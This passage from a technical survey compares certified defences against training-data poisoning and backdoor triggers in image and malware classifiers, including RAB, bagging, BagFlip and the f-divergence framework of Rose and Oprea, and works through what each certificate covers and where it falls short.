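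Adding more noise lets the defender certify a larger total change, but the noise required soon becomes impractical. Suppose 1% of the MNIST images carry a trigger of size 0.1. The total change is then 2.4, and certifying it with 1,000 unanimous votes requires σ of about 1. If 10% carry it, σ has to be about 3, on pixels that range from 0 to 1. No classifier is likely to learn much from such images, let alone produce unanimous votes. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using $f$-Divergences* makes the same objection to RAB and avoids the problem by training each model on a small random sample of the data, which usually contains few of the poisoned images.

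One advantage of the shared budget is that it doesn't limit how many images an attacker can alter. It therefore covers someone who can make tiny changes to the whole dataset, such as the operator of an image-processing service.

### What the certificate compares

A certified prediction is the one the smoothed classifier would have given if the training images had not contained the trigger pattern. The flipped labels would still be in the training set, and the trigger would still be on the test image.

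Suppose an attacker adds a faint pattern to 100 images of the digit 3 and relabels them as 8. The certificate compares the resulting classifier with one trained on the same images without the pattern, still labelled as 8. The second classifier may have learned to misread 3s, and the certificate does not protect against that. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that their defence does not cover label flipping and leave a combined defence to future work.

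The guarantee also does not cover the trigger's direct effect on the test image. Some triggers might fool even a model trained on clean data, as adversarial examples do. The prediction would then be the same with or without the poisoning, so it could be certified but wrong. For this reason, *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2026) lists RAB among the works whose notion of backdoor robustness does not capture joint changes to training and test data.

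Closing this gap seems to weaken the guarantee only slightly. The general theorem in *RAB* also allows independent noise on the test image, which then counts as one more image in the sum for D. For a trigger on 100 training images and the test image, D is √101 times the trigger's size instead of √100 times, or half a percent more. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using $f$-Divergences* extends RAB's bound in this way when it uses RAB as a baseline.

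The extension needs test noise that is independent of the training data, and noise generated from a model's hash depends on that data. Weber and colleagues avoided independent noise because they expected it to weaken the bound, but they give no derivation, and their own proof seems to allow it. Independent noise carries no information about whether the training set is poisoned, so it cannot help the detector. If that is right, it would have fixed the mismatch between training and test images just as well, and also extended the guarantee to the trigger on the test image.

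Extending the guarantee to altered labels is harder because it requires adding noise to the labels, which damages learning much more than adding noise to the pixels.

Neither gap matters for a clean-label attack without a trigger. The labels are correct and the attacker does not change the test image, so the comparison is with a model trained on clean data. RAB therefore provides the guarantee that Rosenfeld and colleagues hoped to get from label noise, if the changes to the images fit within the budget. This condition is restrictive because a feature-collision attack adjusts many pixels in each poisoned image, and all those adjustments add to D.

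### What the experiments certified

Weber and colleagues tested three triggers: a single pixel in the middle of the image, a group of four pixels, and a faint, fixed noise pattern blended over the whole image. Each had an l2 norm of 0.1. For the single pixel, this means its brightness changed by about 25 steps out of 255.

They fine-tuned pre-trained networks on 0.1% of the training images for MNIST and CIFAR-10 (60 and 50 images) and on 1% for ImageNette. They used 1,000 models with σ = 0.5 on MNIST, 1,000 with σ = 0.2 on CIFAR-10, and 200 with σ = 0.2 on ImageNette. The certificates cover only the fine-tuning data, not the pre-training data.

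RAB had little effect on accuracy for ordinary images. Accuracy stayed at about 93% on MNIST and fell from about 60% to 57% on CIFAR-10 and from about 94% to 92% on ImageNette.

For the backdoor tests, the researchers counted only triggered test images that had fooled an undefended network, so that network scores zero by construction. They compared RAB with three empirical defences that try to find and remove poisoned training examples. Activation clustering looks for groups of examples that stand out in the activity of a trained network's last hidden layer. Spectral signatures looks for outliers by decomposing the matrix of the network's internal features. The sphere defence, from Steinhardt and colleagues, looks for outliers after compressing the data to fewer dimensions. The table gives the percentage of these triggered images that each method classified correctly, with the range over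 the three triggers.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAB, certified | 23–24 | 24–25 | 9–16 |
| RAB, measured under attack | 40–41 | 43 | 30–39 |
| Activation clustering, measured | 57–64 | 27–31 | 45–54 |
| Spectral signatures, measured | 3 | 28–31 | 18–53 |
| Sphere defence, measured | 2–3 | 15–17 | 30–42 |

Only the certified row covers every trigger of the stated size. Against the three triggers tested, activation clustering beat RAB on MNIST and ImageNette but lost to it on CIFAR-10. No filter did well in every test, and spectral signatures ranged from 18% to 53% on ImageNette depending on the trigger.

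On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the three triggers gave nearly the same certified accuracy, as one would expect, since the certificate depends on a trigger's size, not its appearance. The results varied more on ImageNette, possibly because each trigger had fooled the undefended network on a different set of images.

It is hard to tell how much poison these figures allow for, partly because the main results do not state r, the number of training images that carried the trigger. RAB's algorithm divides the radius by √r before comparing it with the size of one trigger, but the paper's definition of certified accuracy refers to the formula without that division. If the researchers followed the definition literally, the figures apply to a single poisoned image. In either case, the number of votes limits the coverage. With the settings used, even a unanimous vote could cover a trigger of size 0.1 in at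 most 24 training images on CIFAR-10 and 13 on ImageNette.

Triggers this faint also seem to be weak attacks. Weber and colleagues ran a separate set of tests with differentially private training, which adds noise to each update of the network and limits the influence of any one example. In these tests, triggers of size 0.1 succeeded on 0.2% of MNIST images, 13% to 14% of CIFAR-10 images and about 3% of ImageNet images. A one-pixel trigger of size 1.0 succeeded 96% of the time on CIFAR-10, but the largest radius in the CIFAR-10 results was 0.5, so none of those certificates covered it. Weber and colleagues had hoped that more stable training would produce more lopsided votes, but it did not noticeably improve certified accuracy.

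### An exact version for nearest neighbours

For K-nearest-neighbour classifiers, Weber and colleagues replaced the vote with a calculation, much as Rosenfeld and colleagues had done for least squares. A K-nearest-neighbour classifier finds the K training examples most similar to the test input and outputs the most common label among them. It has no training step, so the noise affects only the distance between each training example and the test input.

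With Gaussian noise, that distance follows a known probability distribution. The defender divides the possible distances into 200 bands and computes the probability that each training example falls into each band. The defender then adds up every way in which K examples could be the nearest to get the probability that each label wins. This is the label's exact share of the vote across all noisy copies, so the certificate holds with certainty and the number of votes no longer limits the radius.

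With K = 3, certifying one input took about 2.5 seconds, two to three times faster than the sampled networks on MNIST and six to seven times faster on CIFAR-10. The computation grows with the square of the number of training examples and steeply with the number of classes, though a much faster algorithm exists for K = 1.

The method worked best on Spambase, a dataset of 4,601 emails, each described by 57 numbers that mostly record how often certain words appear. Ordinary accuracy was 98.4%, compared with 98.7% without noise. Among the triggered emails that had fooled the undefended classifier, the smoothed classifier was correct on 50% to 58% when attacked, and both correct and certified on 33% to 42%.

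Activation clustering, the best of the three filters on MNIST, reached only 8% to 10% here, but the comparison is unfair. All three filters look for outliers in a network's internal features. A nearest-neighbour classifier has no such features, so Weber and colleagues gave the filters its output instead. The poor result therefore shows that activation clustering depends on a particular kind of model, not that the trigger was harder to detect.

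Nearest neighbours did badly on images even before any attack, because comparing raw pixels is a crude way to recognize objects. The smoothed classifier got only 77% of ordinary MNIST images and 19% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images right. On triggered images that had fooled the undefended classifier, certified accuracy was below 2% for both datasets.

A defender could improve accuracy by comparing features from a trained network instead of pixels. But if the noise were added to the features, the certificate would cover only changes up to a certain distance in the network's feature space. A feature-collision attack could reach that limit with very small changes to the pixels.

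## What is gained by training on random subsets as well?

Label noise and RAB both train every model on the whole dataset, including the poison, so the noise has to mask all the altered examples at once. Bagging, an ensemble method from 1996, trains each model on a small random sample of the data and has the models vote. If an attacker has poisoned only a few examples, most samples contain none of them, so most of the models and their votes are the same as they would have been with clean data.

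### A certificate from missing the poison

Suppose a training set has 50,000 examples and an attacker can alter 100 of them, or 0.2%. For each sample, the defender draws k examples at random with replacement, so the same example can turn up twice. The sample contains none of the altered examples with probability 0.998ᵏ, which is about 82% for k = 100.

The certificate assumes the worst about the other 18% of samples, namely that they all vote for the winner before the attack and for the runner-up after it. Even then, the winner's share falls by at most 0.18 and the runner-up's rises by at most 0.18. The prediction is safe if the winner leads by more than 0.36, as in a 70–30 vote. In general, with r altered examples out of n, the lead has to exceed

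2 × (1 − (1 − r/n)ᵏ).

With samples of 500 examples, only 37% are clean. The attack could shift the vote by up to 0.63, so the winner would need a lead of more than 1.26. No lead can exceed 1, so the defender can't certify anything. The largest sample size that still allows certification is 346, at which a sample contains about 0.69 poisoned examples on average. Roughly the same limit on that average applies to a dataset of any size.

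Bagging needs far fewer votes than label noise does, because an attack on bagging can only add a fixed amount to the share of dissenting votes. An attack on noisy labels can multiply that share, so the defender has to show that dissent is extremely rare. With samples of 100 and a 0.001 chance of error, 1,000 models that vote unanimously certify a prediction against 338 altered examples. An unlimited number of unanimous models would raise that only to 345, because the sample size sets the limit.

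### Bagging in practice

Researchers had proposed bagging as an empirical defence against poisoning in 2011. In *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jia, Cao and Gong (2021) proved that bagging gives certified robustness with any base learner. They also showed that no larger radius than theirs can be certified from the learner's vote shares alone.

The certificate from training on random subsets holds up to a certain number of altered training examples, even if the attacker changes an example's label, its entire image, or both. It therefore covers the altered labels that RAB leaves out, and clean-label attacks too large for RAB's budget. It does not cover a trigger on the test image.

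With random subsets, the guarantee also covers examples that the attacker inserts or deletes. A deletion can only take votes from the winner and an insertion can only add votes for the runner-up, but an alteration can do both, so the defender can certify fewer alterations. In the example above, with samples of 100 and a lead of 0.5, the defender can certify 345 deletions, 203 insertions or 143 alterations.

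Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 networks on MNIST, each on 100 of the 60,000 training images. With 100 training images poisoned in any way, certified accuracy was 91.1%. They used the same networks for all 10,000 test images and divided the 0.001 chance of error among those images, so all the certificates hold simultaneously with 99.9% confidence.

CIFAR-10 is harder because a network cannot learn much about photographs from 100 examples. With the default sample of 500 images, the formula gives a certificate against at most 69 poisoned images, or 0.14% of the training set, even when the vote is unanimous. Larger samples gave better accuracy on clean data, but certified accuracy then fell faster as the number of poisoned images increased. Using features from a network pre-trained on ImageNet made samples of 100 sufficient and substantially improved certified accuracy. Like the other certificates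 that rely on pre-training, these assume that nobody poisoned the pre-trained network.

On MNIST 1/7, bagging reached 96.95% certified accuracy with 50 poisoned images, where the earlier smoothing methods scored zero. This comparison understates the strength of the label-flipping defence of Rosenfeld and colleagues, because Jia and colleagues extended it to add noise to every pixel as well and then counted one poisoned image as 785 separate changes. Against an attacker who can only flip labels, the original linear version kept 64% certified accuracy on this dataset at 2,000 flips, whereas bagging certifies nothing beyond about 870, even with samples of only ten images.

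### Other ways of choosing the sample

In *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) found that a random selection scheme gives a certificate if the attack changes the probability of drawing any particular clean sample by no more than a known factor. They also worked out the required lead for sampling with replacement, sampling without replacement, and binomial selection, in which each example enters the sample independently with the same probability.

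The choice of sampling method hardly matters. On MNIST 1/7 with samples of about ten images, certified accuracy reached zero at 855 poisoned images without replacement, 857 with replacement and 868 with binomial selection. On the full MNIST and CIFAR-10, the methods were almost indistinguishable. Chen and colleagues' bound for bagging is tighter than that of Jia and colleagues, as they state, but the difference comes from two rounding terms, each smaller than 1/nᵏ, which is less than 10⁻⁴¹ for samples of ten from MNIST 1/7.

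Small samples often have unbalanced classes. With ten equally common classes, a sample of 30 misses any given class 4% of the time, and a sample of ten misses it 35% of the time. Models trained on unbalanced samples tend to favour the most common class in their sample, and because that class varies between samples, their votes are split. Chen and colleagues countered this by reweighting the classes during training.

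The defender can also use data known to be clean. Adding all of it to every sample does not increase the chance of drawing poison, and in experiments it raised certified accuracy at every level of poisoning. If the attacker can poison only certain classes, the defender can split the task in two. In a test where only the 9s were suspect, the voting models only had to separate 9s from everything else, and a single network trained on the clean digits classified the other digits. Certified accuracy was higher than with ordinary bagging at every level of poisoning.

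All these schemes limit how many models a poisoned example can influence. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) calls bagging the only certified defence against this kind of poisoning that works with any learner, counting methods that divide the data into fixed parts as variants of bagging.

### Combining samples with random flips

Bagging's certificate assumes that a single poisoned example gives the attacker complete control of a model. That is reasonable if the attacker can replace the example with anything, but very pessimistic if the attacker can change only one pixel of it. *BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) adds noise so that the certificate can account for how much the attacker can change each example.

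BagFlip draws a sample with replacement and then randomly changes some of the pixel values and labels in it. Against backdoors, it also randomizes the test image. Each pixel can take only a few discrete values and keeps its original value with a fixed probability. The certificate covers r poisoned examples with up to s changes in each. For backdoors, it also covers up to s changed pixels in the test image.

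The proof uses the same exact counting as for label flips. If pixels are black or white and keep their value with probability 0.8, one altered pixel gives four-to-one evidence about which dataset a noisy sample came from. Zhang and colleagues group the outcomes by the number of poisoned examples in the sample and by how strong the pixel evidence is for one dataset over the other. All outcomes in a group give equally strong evidence, so finding the worst case takes one calculation per group instead of one per outcome.

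The table compares certified accuracy on MNIST, in percent, when the attacker can change one pixel in each poisoned image but cannot change the test image. Both methods use samples of 100, and BagFlip keeps each pixel's value with probability 0.8.

| Share of images poisoned | 0% | 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% | 2% | 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagging | 94.5 | 66.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BagFlip | 90.7 | 73.9 | 46.2 | 33.4 | 24.2 | 5.1 |

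The noise lowers accuracy on clean data by four points and more than triples the amount of poison the defender can certify against. The benefit disappears quickly as the attacker's changes grow, and plain bagging did better once the attacker could alter eight pixels per image. When the attacker could make unlimited changes to 0.53% of the images, bagging certified 61% and BagFlip 39%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested backdoors with one-pixel triggers. On the easy task of telling handwritten 0s from 1s, their method's certified accuracy was 92% with 3% of the training images poisoned, while RAB certified nothing even at 1.5%. On telling aeroplanes from birds in CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 29% with 0.2% poisoned, below the 50% a classifier would score by always answering "bird". On all ten CIFAR-10 classes and on EMBER, a malware dataset, the certified radius for backdoors was almost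 zero.

They also compared BagFlip with the method of Wang and colleagues on MNIST 1/7, this time letting the attacker change labels. BagFlip certified 60% with 0.5% of the training images poisoned. But the attacker could make only one change per example, either adding a one-pixel trigger to the image or changing its label. The result therefore does not cover the usual kind of backdoor, in which the attacker does both.

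### Four separate budgets

BagFlip has one allowance for pixels and labels, and the same noise for both. It can't handle label changes at all if pixels have two possible values and there are ten classes. It also works only for attacks measured by the number of changed pixels. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using $f$-Divergences*, published by Evan Rose and Alina Oprea in 2026, removes these restrictions by giving the attacker four separate budgets:

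- the number of training examples the attacker can alter
- how far the attacker can move each altered input, for example in l2 norm
- whether the attacker can also change the labels of those examples
- how far the attacker can move the test input

The attacker can replace examples but not insert or delete them, so in that respect the threat model is narrower than bagging's.

The defender draws a random sample, adds noise to each input in it, randomly changes some labels, trains a model, and adds noise to the test input before classifying it. Any of these steps can be left out. Without noise the procedure is bagging, and without sampling it becomes RAB or the label-flipping defence. Rose and Oprea show that the procedure gives the same certificates as BagFlip in every setting BagFlip covers.

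The proof has to handle a very large mixture, because a sample of 500 from 50,000 examples can be drawn in 50,000⁵⁰⁰ ways and each sample has its own noisy versions. It compares the clean and poisoned datasets one sample at a time, matching samples that contain the same positions in the list. For each matched pair, the difference depends only on how many poisoned examples the sample contains. The defender calculates a bound for each possible number and averages the bounds, weighting each by how likely that number is.

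For the simplest measure of difference, called total variation, the calculation is short. Total variation is the most that the probability of any event can change between two distributions, so it directly limits how far a vote share can move. For two clouds of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and centres a distance D apart, it equals 2Φ(D/2σ) − 1. If a sample contains s poisoned images and the attacker moved each by at most ε, then D is at most ε√s. The shift in any vote share is therefore at most

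Σ P(s) × (2Φ(ε√s / 2σ) − 1),

where P(s) is the probability that a sample contains s poisoned images.

Adding noise makes a certificate possible with the samples of 500 in the earlier example. Suppose σ equals ε, so the noise is as large as the change allowed per image. A sample has no poisoned images 37% of the time, and its vote cannot shift. It has one poisoned image another 37% of the time, and noise limits the shift to 0.38, compared with a limit of 1 for bagging alone. With two poisoned images (18% of samples) the limit is 0.52, and with three (6%) it is 0.61. The weighted average, including the few samples with more, is about 0.29, down from 0.63 without noise. A lead of twice that, 0.58, is now enough for a certificate.

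Sampling requires less noise than RAB. RAB trains on all 100 poisoned images, so its noise has to scale with √100 = 10 times the change to each image. A sample of 500 contains one poisoned image on average, so noise about as large as the change to one image is enough.

### What a trigger on the test image costs

To include a trigger on the test image, the defender adds its squared size to ε²s before taking the square root. With RAB this made little difference, because the sum already covered 100 images. With sampling, each model trains on only about one poisoned image, so a trigger of the same size on the test image roughly doubles the evidence. In the example, the largest possible shift rises from 0.29 to just over 0.50, and the defender can no longer certify anything from total variation alone.

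Rose and Oprea get better bounds by using a family of measures called hockey-stick divergences. For any number β, the hockey-stick divergence is the most by which an event's probability after the attack can exceed β times its original probability. Total variation is the case β = 1. A larger β gives a better bound when dissenting votes are rare, because multiplying a small share by two or three still leaves it small. With two labels and β of about 2.5, a winning share of about 91.5% is enough to certify the example with the trigger. Without the trigger, 79% was enough.

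If the defender knows the exact hockey-stick divergences for every β, the certificate is the best possible from vote shares alone. The averaging step makes the bounds slightly conservative because it allows for a base learner that also receives the positions its sample came from. Ordinary learners don't receive these positions, so the smoothed classifier may withstand more than the certificate guarantees. BagFlip's proof is conservative in the same way.

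### What the combined method certified

Rose and Oprea tested the method on MNIST 1/7 with a trigger of l2 norm 1 on both the poisoned training images and the test image. Its certified accuracy was still over 45% when 2% of the training set was poisoned, while RAB's had fallen to zero by 0.5%.

The gap is real, but RAB had no chance even at 0.5% poisoning. At the largest noise level tested, σ = 1, even 10,000 unanimous votes would let it cover fewer than ten images with triggers of this size, while 0.5% of this dataset is 65 images and 2% is 260. The 45% is also less than a classifier would score on this two-class task by always giving the same answer, so the result shows that certificates exist at 2% poisoning, but not that the classifier is useful there.

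As with BagFlip, limiting how much each image can change helps only when the limit is small. In tests on MNIST without a trigger, using samples of 100 and σ = 0.5, the method certified much more poison than bagging when each image could change by an l2 norm of 1, but had almost no advantage at a norm of 2. A change of 2 is four times σ, and by the formula, the noise then reduces the possible shift from one poisoned image only from 1 to 0.95. Switching four pixels from black to white gives a norm of 2, so even a white three-by-three patch is too large for the noise to help.

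Bagging without noise always had the best accuracy when the data was not poisoned. Rose and Oprea conclude that if masking the attack takes enough noise to make the inputs unrecognizable, the defender should add no noise and rely on small samples.

The shape of the noise mattered less than its size. Gaussian noise was the best general choice. Uniform noise was competitive only when the researchers measured changes by the sum of their absolute sizes and poisoning was below about 1.2%. On the same measure, Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than Gaussian noise, did slightly better at 1.5% poisoning and above.

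Label noise helped only on the two-class tasks, but there the gain could be considerable. On MNIST 1/7, heavy noise on both images and labels produced certificates with up to 3.5% of the training set poisoned. With the same samples of 30 training images, bagging alone cannot certify anything beyond 2.3%, however many models vote.

### The cost of an ensemble

Training on samples reduces the computation needed for each model. In the MNIST experiments of Rose and Oprea, a network trained on a sample of 100 images processed 20,000 images during training, counting repeats, while a network trained on the full dataset for the RAB comparison processed 1.2 million. The reduction is much smaller for harder tasks. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on a sample of 1,000 processed 200,000 images, compared with 500,000 for one trained on the full dataset.

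The defender still needs a thousand or more models. Zhang and colleagues took about 16 hours on one graphics processor to train 1,000 small networks for MNIST. Each prediction then requires running all of them. The chance of error also covers only a fixed number of predictions, after which the defender has to train new models or accept a higher chance that some certificate is wrong.

Calculating the certificates can take a lot of time and memory too. On MNIST, the table that converts vote counts into certified radii took 16 seconds to compute for bagging, while the exact table for BagFlip took 85 hours. Zhang and colleagues cut this to two hours by leaving out samples with unusually many poisoned examples, which are so rare that the certificates barely change. Wang and colleagues' method would have needed about 8,000 terabytes of memory for the same dataset. Rose and Oprea's bounds are faster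 to compute than BagFlip's when the attacker can change only a few pixels, because the amount of computation depends on the number of changed pixels and not on the size of the image.

### How to balance sampling and noise

Smaller samples and stronger noise make certificates easier to obtain but make the models worse. The table shows the effect of each in the example with 100 poisoned images out of 50,000, using total variation and no trigger on the test image.

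| Sample size | Noise (σ) | Largest shift in a vote share | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 100 | equal to the allowed change | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 500 | none | 0.63 | impossible |
| 500 | equal to the allowed change | 0.29 | 0.58 |

The defender can calculate the last column before training anything. The lead the models achieve depends on how well the learner copes with few or noisy examples, so the defender has to train an ensemble for each combination to measure it. A larger sample with noise is better than a smaller one without it only if the extra examples add more to the lead than the noise takes away.

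Rose and Oprea write that they do not understand this trade-off very well, and they leave open which noise would work best against complex backdoor attacks. Their own settings follow no obvious rule. On MNIST they used samples of 30 against altered images and labels, but samples of 300 with heavier noise against backdoors. They suggest that taking the dataset and the learner into account could improve certificates. The proof currently has to allow for a learner that a single poisoned example can control completely, even if that example would barely affect the network in use.

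## Which attacks does a certificate cover, and which fall outside it?

A certificate covers every attack inside its threat model, including those no one has invented yet, but offers no protection against even simple attacks outside it. If a prediction is certified against the relabelling of up to 100 training emails, an attacker might still change it by relabelling 101, or by rewording one.

The table shows what each smoothing method allows the attacker to change, where r is a number of training examples.

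| Method | Examples altered | Size of the change | Labels | Trigger on the test input | Insertions and deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label noise (Rosenfeld and colleagues) | up to r | inputs stay fixed | yes | no | no |
| Noise on pixels and labels (Wang, Cao and colleagues) | any number | one limit on the total number of changed pixels and labels | yes | yes, within the same total | no |
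| *RAB* | any number | one l2 limit for the whole training set | no | no | no |
| Bagging (Jia and colleagues) | up to r | unlimited | yes | no | yes |
| BagFlip | up to r | a number of pixels per example | only if labels and pixels have equally many possible values | yes | no |
| Sampling plus noise (Rose and Oprea) | up to r | a chosen norm per example | yes | yes, with its own limit | no |

No method covers everything that the others cover, though the framework of Rose and Oprea comes closest.

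The radii also have different units, and converting between them loses information. To compare their method with RAB, Rose and Oprea multiplied the largest change per image by the square root of the number of altered images. This conversion does not work in reverse because RAB's attacker may alter every image in the dataset. Similarly, a limit on brightness changes does not usefully limit the number of changed pixels, since an attacker can change every pixel slightly. BagFlip can therefore certify no more than bagging does against such an attacker.

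### Certified sizes next to real attacks

*Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024) describes a typical clean-label attack as one that poisons about 1% of the training data and keeps each change within a norm limit. On CIFAR-10, 1% is 500 images. For altered test images, *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) mentions 8 and 16 of the 255 brightness steps as widely studied limits.

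Suppose a poisoner uses the smaller of these, 8/255. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 in total. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an l2 norm of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. Doing this to 500 images gives a combined norm of √500 × 1.74, or about 39.

Noise alone certifies far less than that. With σ = 0.5, a unanimous vote of 1,000 models certifies a total change of 1.23. With the σ = 0.2 that Weber and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, it certifies 0.49. Neither covers even one fully altered image. An attacker who altered 500 images could change each pixel value by only a quarter of a brightness step and stay within 1.23. To cover the full attack with 1,000 models, the defender would need σ of about 16, on pixels that range from 0 to 1.

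The figure of 39 is an upper limit, because a real attack may not use its full allowance on every pixel. To fall within the certified radius, though, it could use no more than about a thirtieth of that allowance on average. An attack outside the radius may still fail.

Sampling reduces the number of poisoned images each model trains on, but not the size of the change to each image. At σ = 0.35, which Rose and Oprea used in one of their CIFAR-10 experiments, noise lowers the most that one poisoned image can shift the vote from 1 to 0.987, so the certificate is practically the same as bagging's. To certify a prediction at 1% poisoning, bagging can use samples of at most 68 images, or 28 if the winning class leads by 0.5. Twenty-eight images is about three per class, so the defender would probably need features from a trusted pre-trained network.

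### Changes that people barely notice

The l2 norm measures the total change in brightness, which is a poor guide to what a person would notice or object to. Adding a white three-by-three-pixel sticker to a black part of a colour photograph makes a change with a norm of 5.2, but someone could see the sticker and not object to it.

Small geometric changes can have even larger norms. Suppose a handwritten 1 is a white vertical stroke, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, on a black background. Moving it one pixel to the right turns 20 white pixels black and 20 black pixels white, so the change has a norm of 6.3. A person still sees the same digit in almost the same place. A slight warp of a detailed photograph can also have a large norm because it moves many edges at once.

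Backdoor triggers can also be meaningful parts of a scene. The poisoning survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) lists these semantic triggers separately from patches and from functional triggers, which transform the whole image. Examples in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) include green cars, cars with racing stripes, and cars in front of a wall with vertical stripes. If an attacker repaints a car that fills a quarter of a CIFAR-10 image, changing two of the three colour values by 0.5 in each of the car's pixels, the norm of the change is 11.3.

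Adithya A, Samavedam and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* that semantic triggers can work without any manipulation of the image. Suppose the training set already contains 100 photographs of green cars, and the attacker relabels them as trucks. No pixel has changed, so the l2 distance is zero. RAB's certificate then holds trivially but is useless, because both training sets it compares contain the false labels. A label-flipping or bagging certificate with a radius of at least 100 does cover the attack.

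If the attacker instead uploads 100 new photographs of green cars with false labels, the label-flipping certificate no longer applies because the training set has gained examples, but bagging still covers the attack. Cinà and colleagues describe a real attack of this kind, in which extremists submitted pictures of portable ovens on wheels, tagged as "Jewish baby strollers", to poison Google's image search.

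Methods that count altered training examples can cover meaningful triggers, such as a car being green, because the proof doesn't depend on what the trigger looks like. These methods don't certify changes to the test image, but a photograph of a real green car contains the trigger without being altered. A bagging certificate for that photograph means that training on the clean data would have given it the same label, which is the protection a defender wants against a backdoor. If the attacker adds the trigger digitally, the certificate still means that clean training would have given the altered image the same label, but it doesn't guarantee that label for the unaltered image.

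*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) notes that many empirical defences also have difficulty with triggers made from ordinary features, because these defences look for low-level anomalies.

The defender could also measure the change differently. Weber and colleagues acknowledge in *RAB* that their method covers only triggers with a bounded norm, and they suggest borrowing from work that smooths over transformations of test images. For example, the defender could rotate each training image by a random angle and express the certified radius in degrees. This suits changes that a few numbers can describe, such as a rotation or a shift in brightness. There is no obvious quantity to randomize for a trigger like a striped wall behind a car.

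### Why large inputs are harder to certify

A limit of 8 brightness steps per pixel caps the largest single change, which is called the l∞ norm. Certifying against this limit directly might seem better than converting it to an l2 limit. Both are lp norms, which are calculated by raising the size of each change to the power p, adding the results, and taking the p-th root. As p grows, the largest change counts for more, and l∞ is the limiting case.

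Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that the direct route cannot help much. They considered noise that is independent in each of an input's d values and has the same distribution everywhere. If the noise level stays fixed and p is greater than 2, the largest lp radius that smoothing can certify shrinks at least as fast as

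1 / d^(1/2 − 1/p).

For l∞, this is 1/√d.

The proof uses a simple classifier that adds up all d input values and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. If the attacker raises every value by ε, the total rises by εd. Noise with standard deviation σ in each value typically moves the total by only about σ√d, because positive and negative values mostly cancel. The ratio of the attack's effect to the noise is therefore ε√d/σ, which grows with the size of the input, so ε has to shrink as 1/√d to keep the prediction safe.

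Changing the shape of the noise doesn't avoid this, because the sum of many independent values is close to a bell curve whatever distribution they come from. Gaussian noise already achieves the rate in the formula, so other independent noise cannot improve how the radius depends on d.

A certificate with an l2 radius of 1 covers a change of up to 4.6 brightness steps in every value of one CIFAR-10 image. For an ImageNet photograph at the common size of 224 × 224 pixels, it covers a change of about two thirds of a step in every value. For the entire CIFAR-10 training set, which has 154 million values, it covers a fiftieth of a step.

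Blum and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the other direction, by asking how much noise a given radius requires. Their result holds for any noise distribution, including one in which the noise in different pixels is related. Suppose the defender wants every prediction with a lead above δ to be safe when each value can change by up to ε. The average variance of the noise then has to be at least

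(ε²d / 800) × (1 − δ)/δ².

For a single CIFAR-10 image, with ε = 8/255 and a lead of 0.5, this requires a standard deviation of 0.09. The bound is loose here, since Gaussian noise would need a standard deviation of about 2.6. The theorem also applies to a training set written as one long list of values. If the attacker can change every value in the CIFAR-10 training set by 8/255, the noise needs a standard deviation of at least 19. Even if the defender certifies only predictions with a lead above 0.9, the standard deviation must be nearly 5, which is enough noise to hide the images completely.

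*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) derives another limit from the geometry of the norm. This limit applies even if the noise distribution depends on the input.

Kumar and colleagues found no such decline for l2 certificates. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) gives an upper bound on the l2 radius that contains a factor of 1/√d. The two results are compatible because the other factor in the bound depends on the total length of the noise vector, which grows as √d when σ is fixed, so the two effects cancel for Gaussian noise.

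These limits assume that the defender knows only the vote shares under one noise distribution. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023), a review, describes double-sampling smoothing, which also collects votes under a second distribution. With suitable classifiers, it can certify an l2 radius that grows as √d, which would offset the loss in converting to l∞. Against poisoning, the defender would need to train a second ensemble to collect those votes.

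Bagging avoids the problem because its budget is measured in examples. An altered photograph counts as one, whether it has 3,000 pixel values or 150,000.

### Limits in time instead of numbers

A certificate that bounds the number of poisoned examples is useful only if the attacker cannot easily add more, which is doubtful on many systems. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) points out that one person can pose as many users, and that anyone can keep posting poisoned material on the web. It adds that existing defences may tolerate poison in as little as 0.1% of the dataset. An attacker who learns the limit can add enough poison to exceed it.

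They instead limit when the attack happens, and let the attacker insert or remove any number of examples during that time. They measure the attack's timing by its *earliness*, the time from the first poisoned example to the end of data collection, and its *duration*, the time from the first poisoned example to the last.

Both measures depend on reliable dates. Wang and Feizi assume that the attacker cannot set an example's date directly, though the attacker can choose when to post, or block a genuine upload and resubmit it later. A company can record when its users create data, and someone collecting web pages can use the publication date or the date they first saw the page. The choice matters if pages can change, because when an attacker edits an old article, the poisoned version keeps the old publication date unless the collector records when each version appeared.

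Wang and Feizi also propose a simple defence called *temporal aggregation*. At each update, the defender trains one new model on the data from the last few periods, and the most recent models vote. The method adds no noise, and its certificates hold with certainty if training is deterministic.

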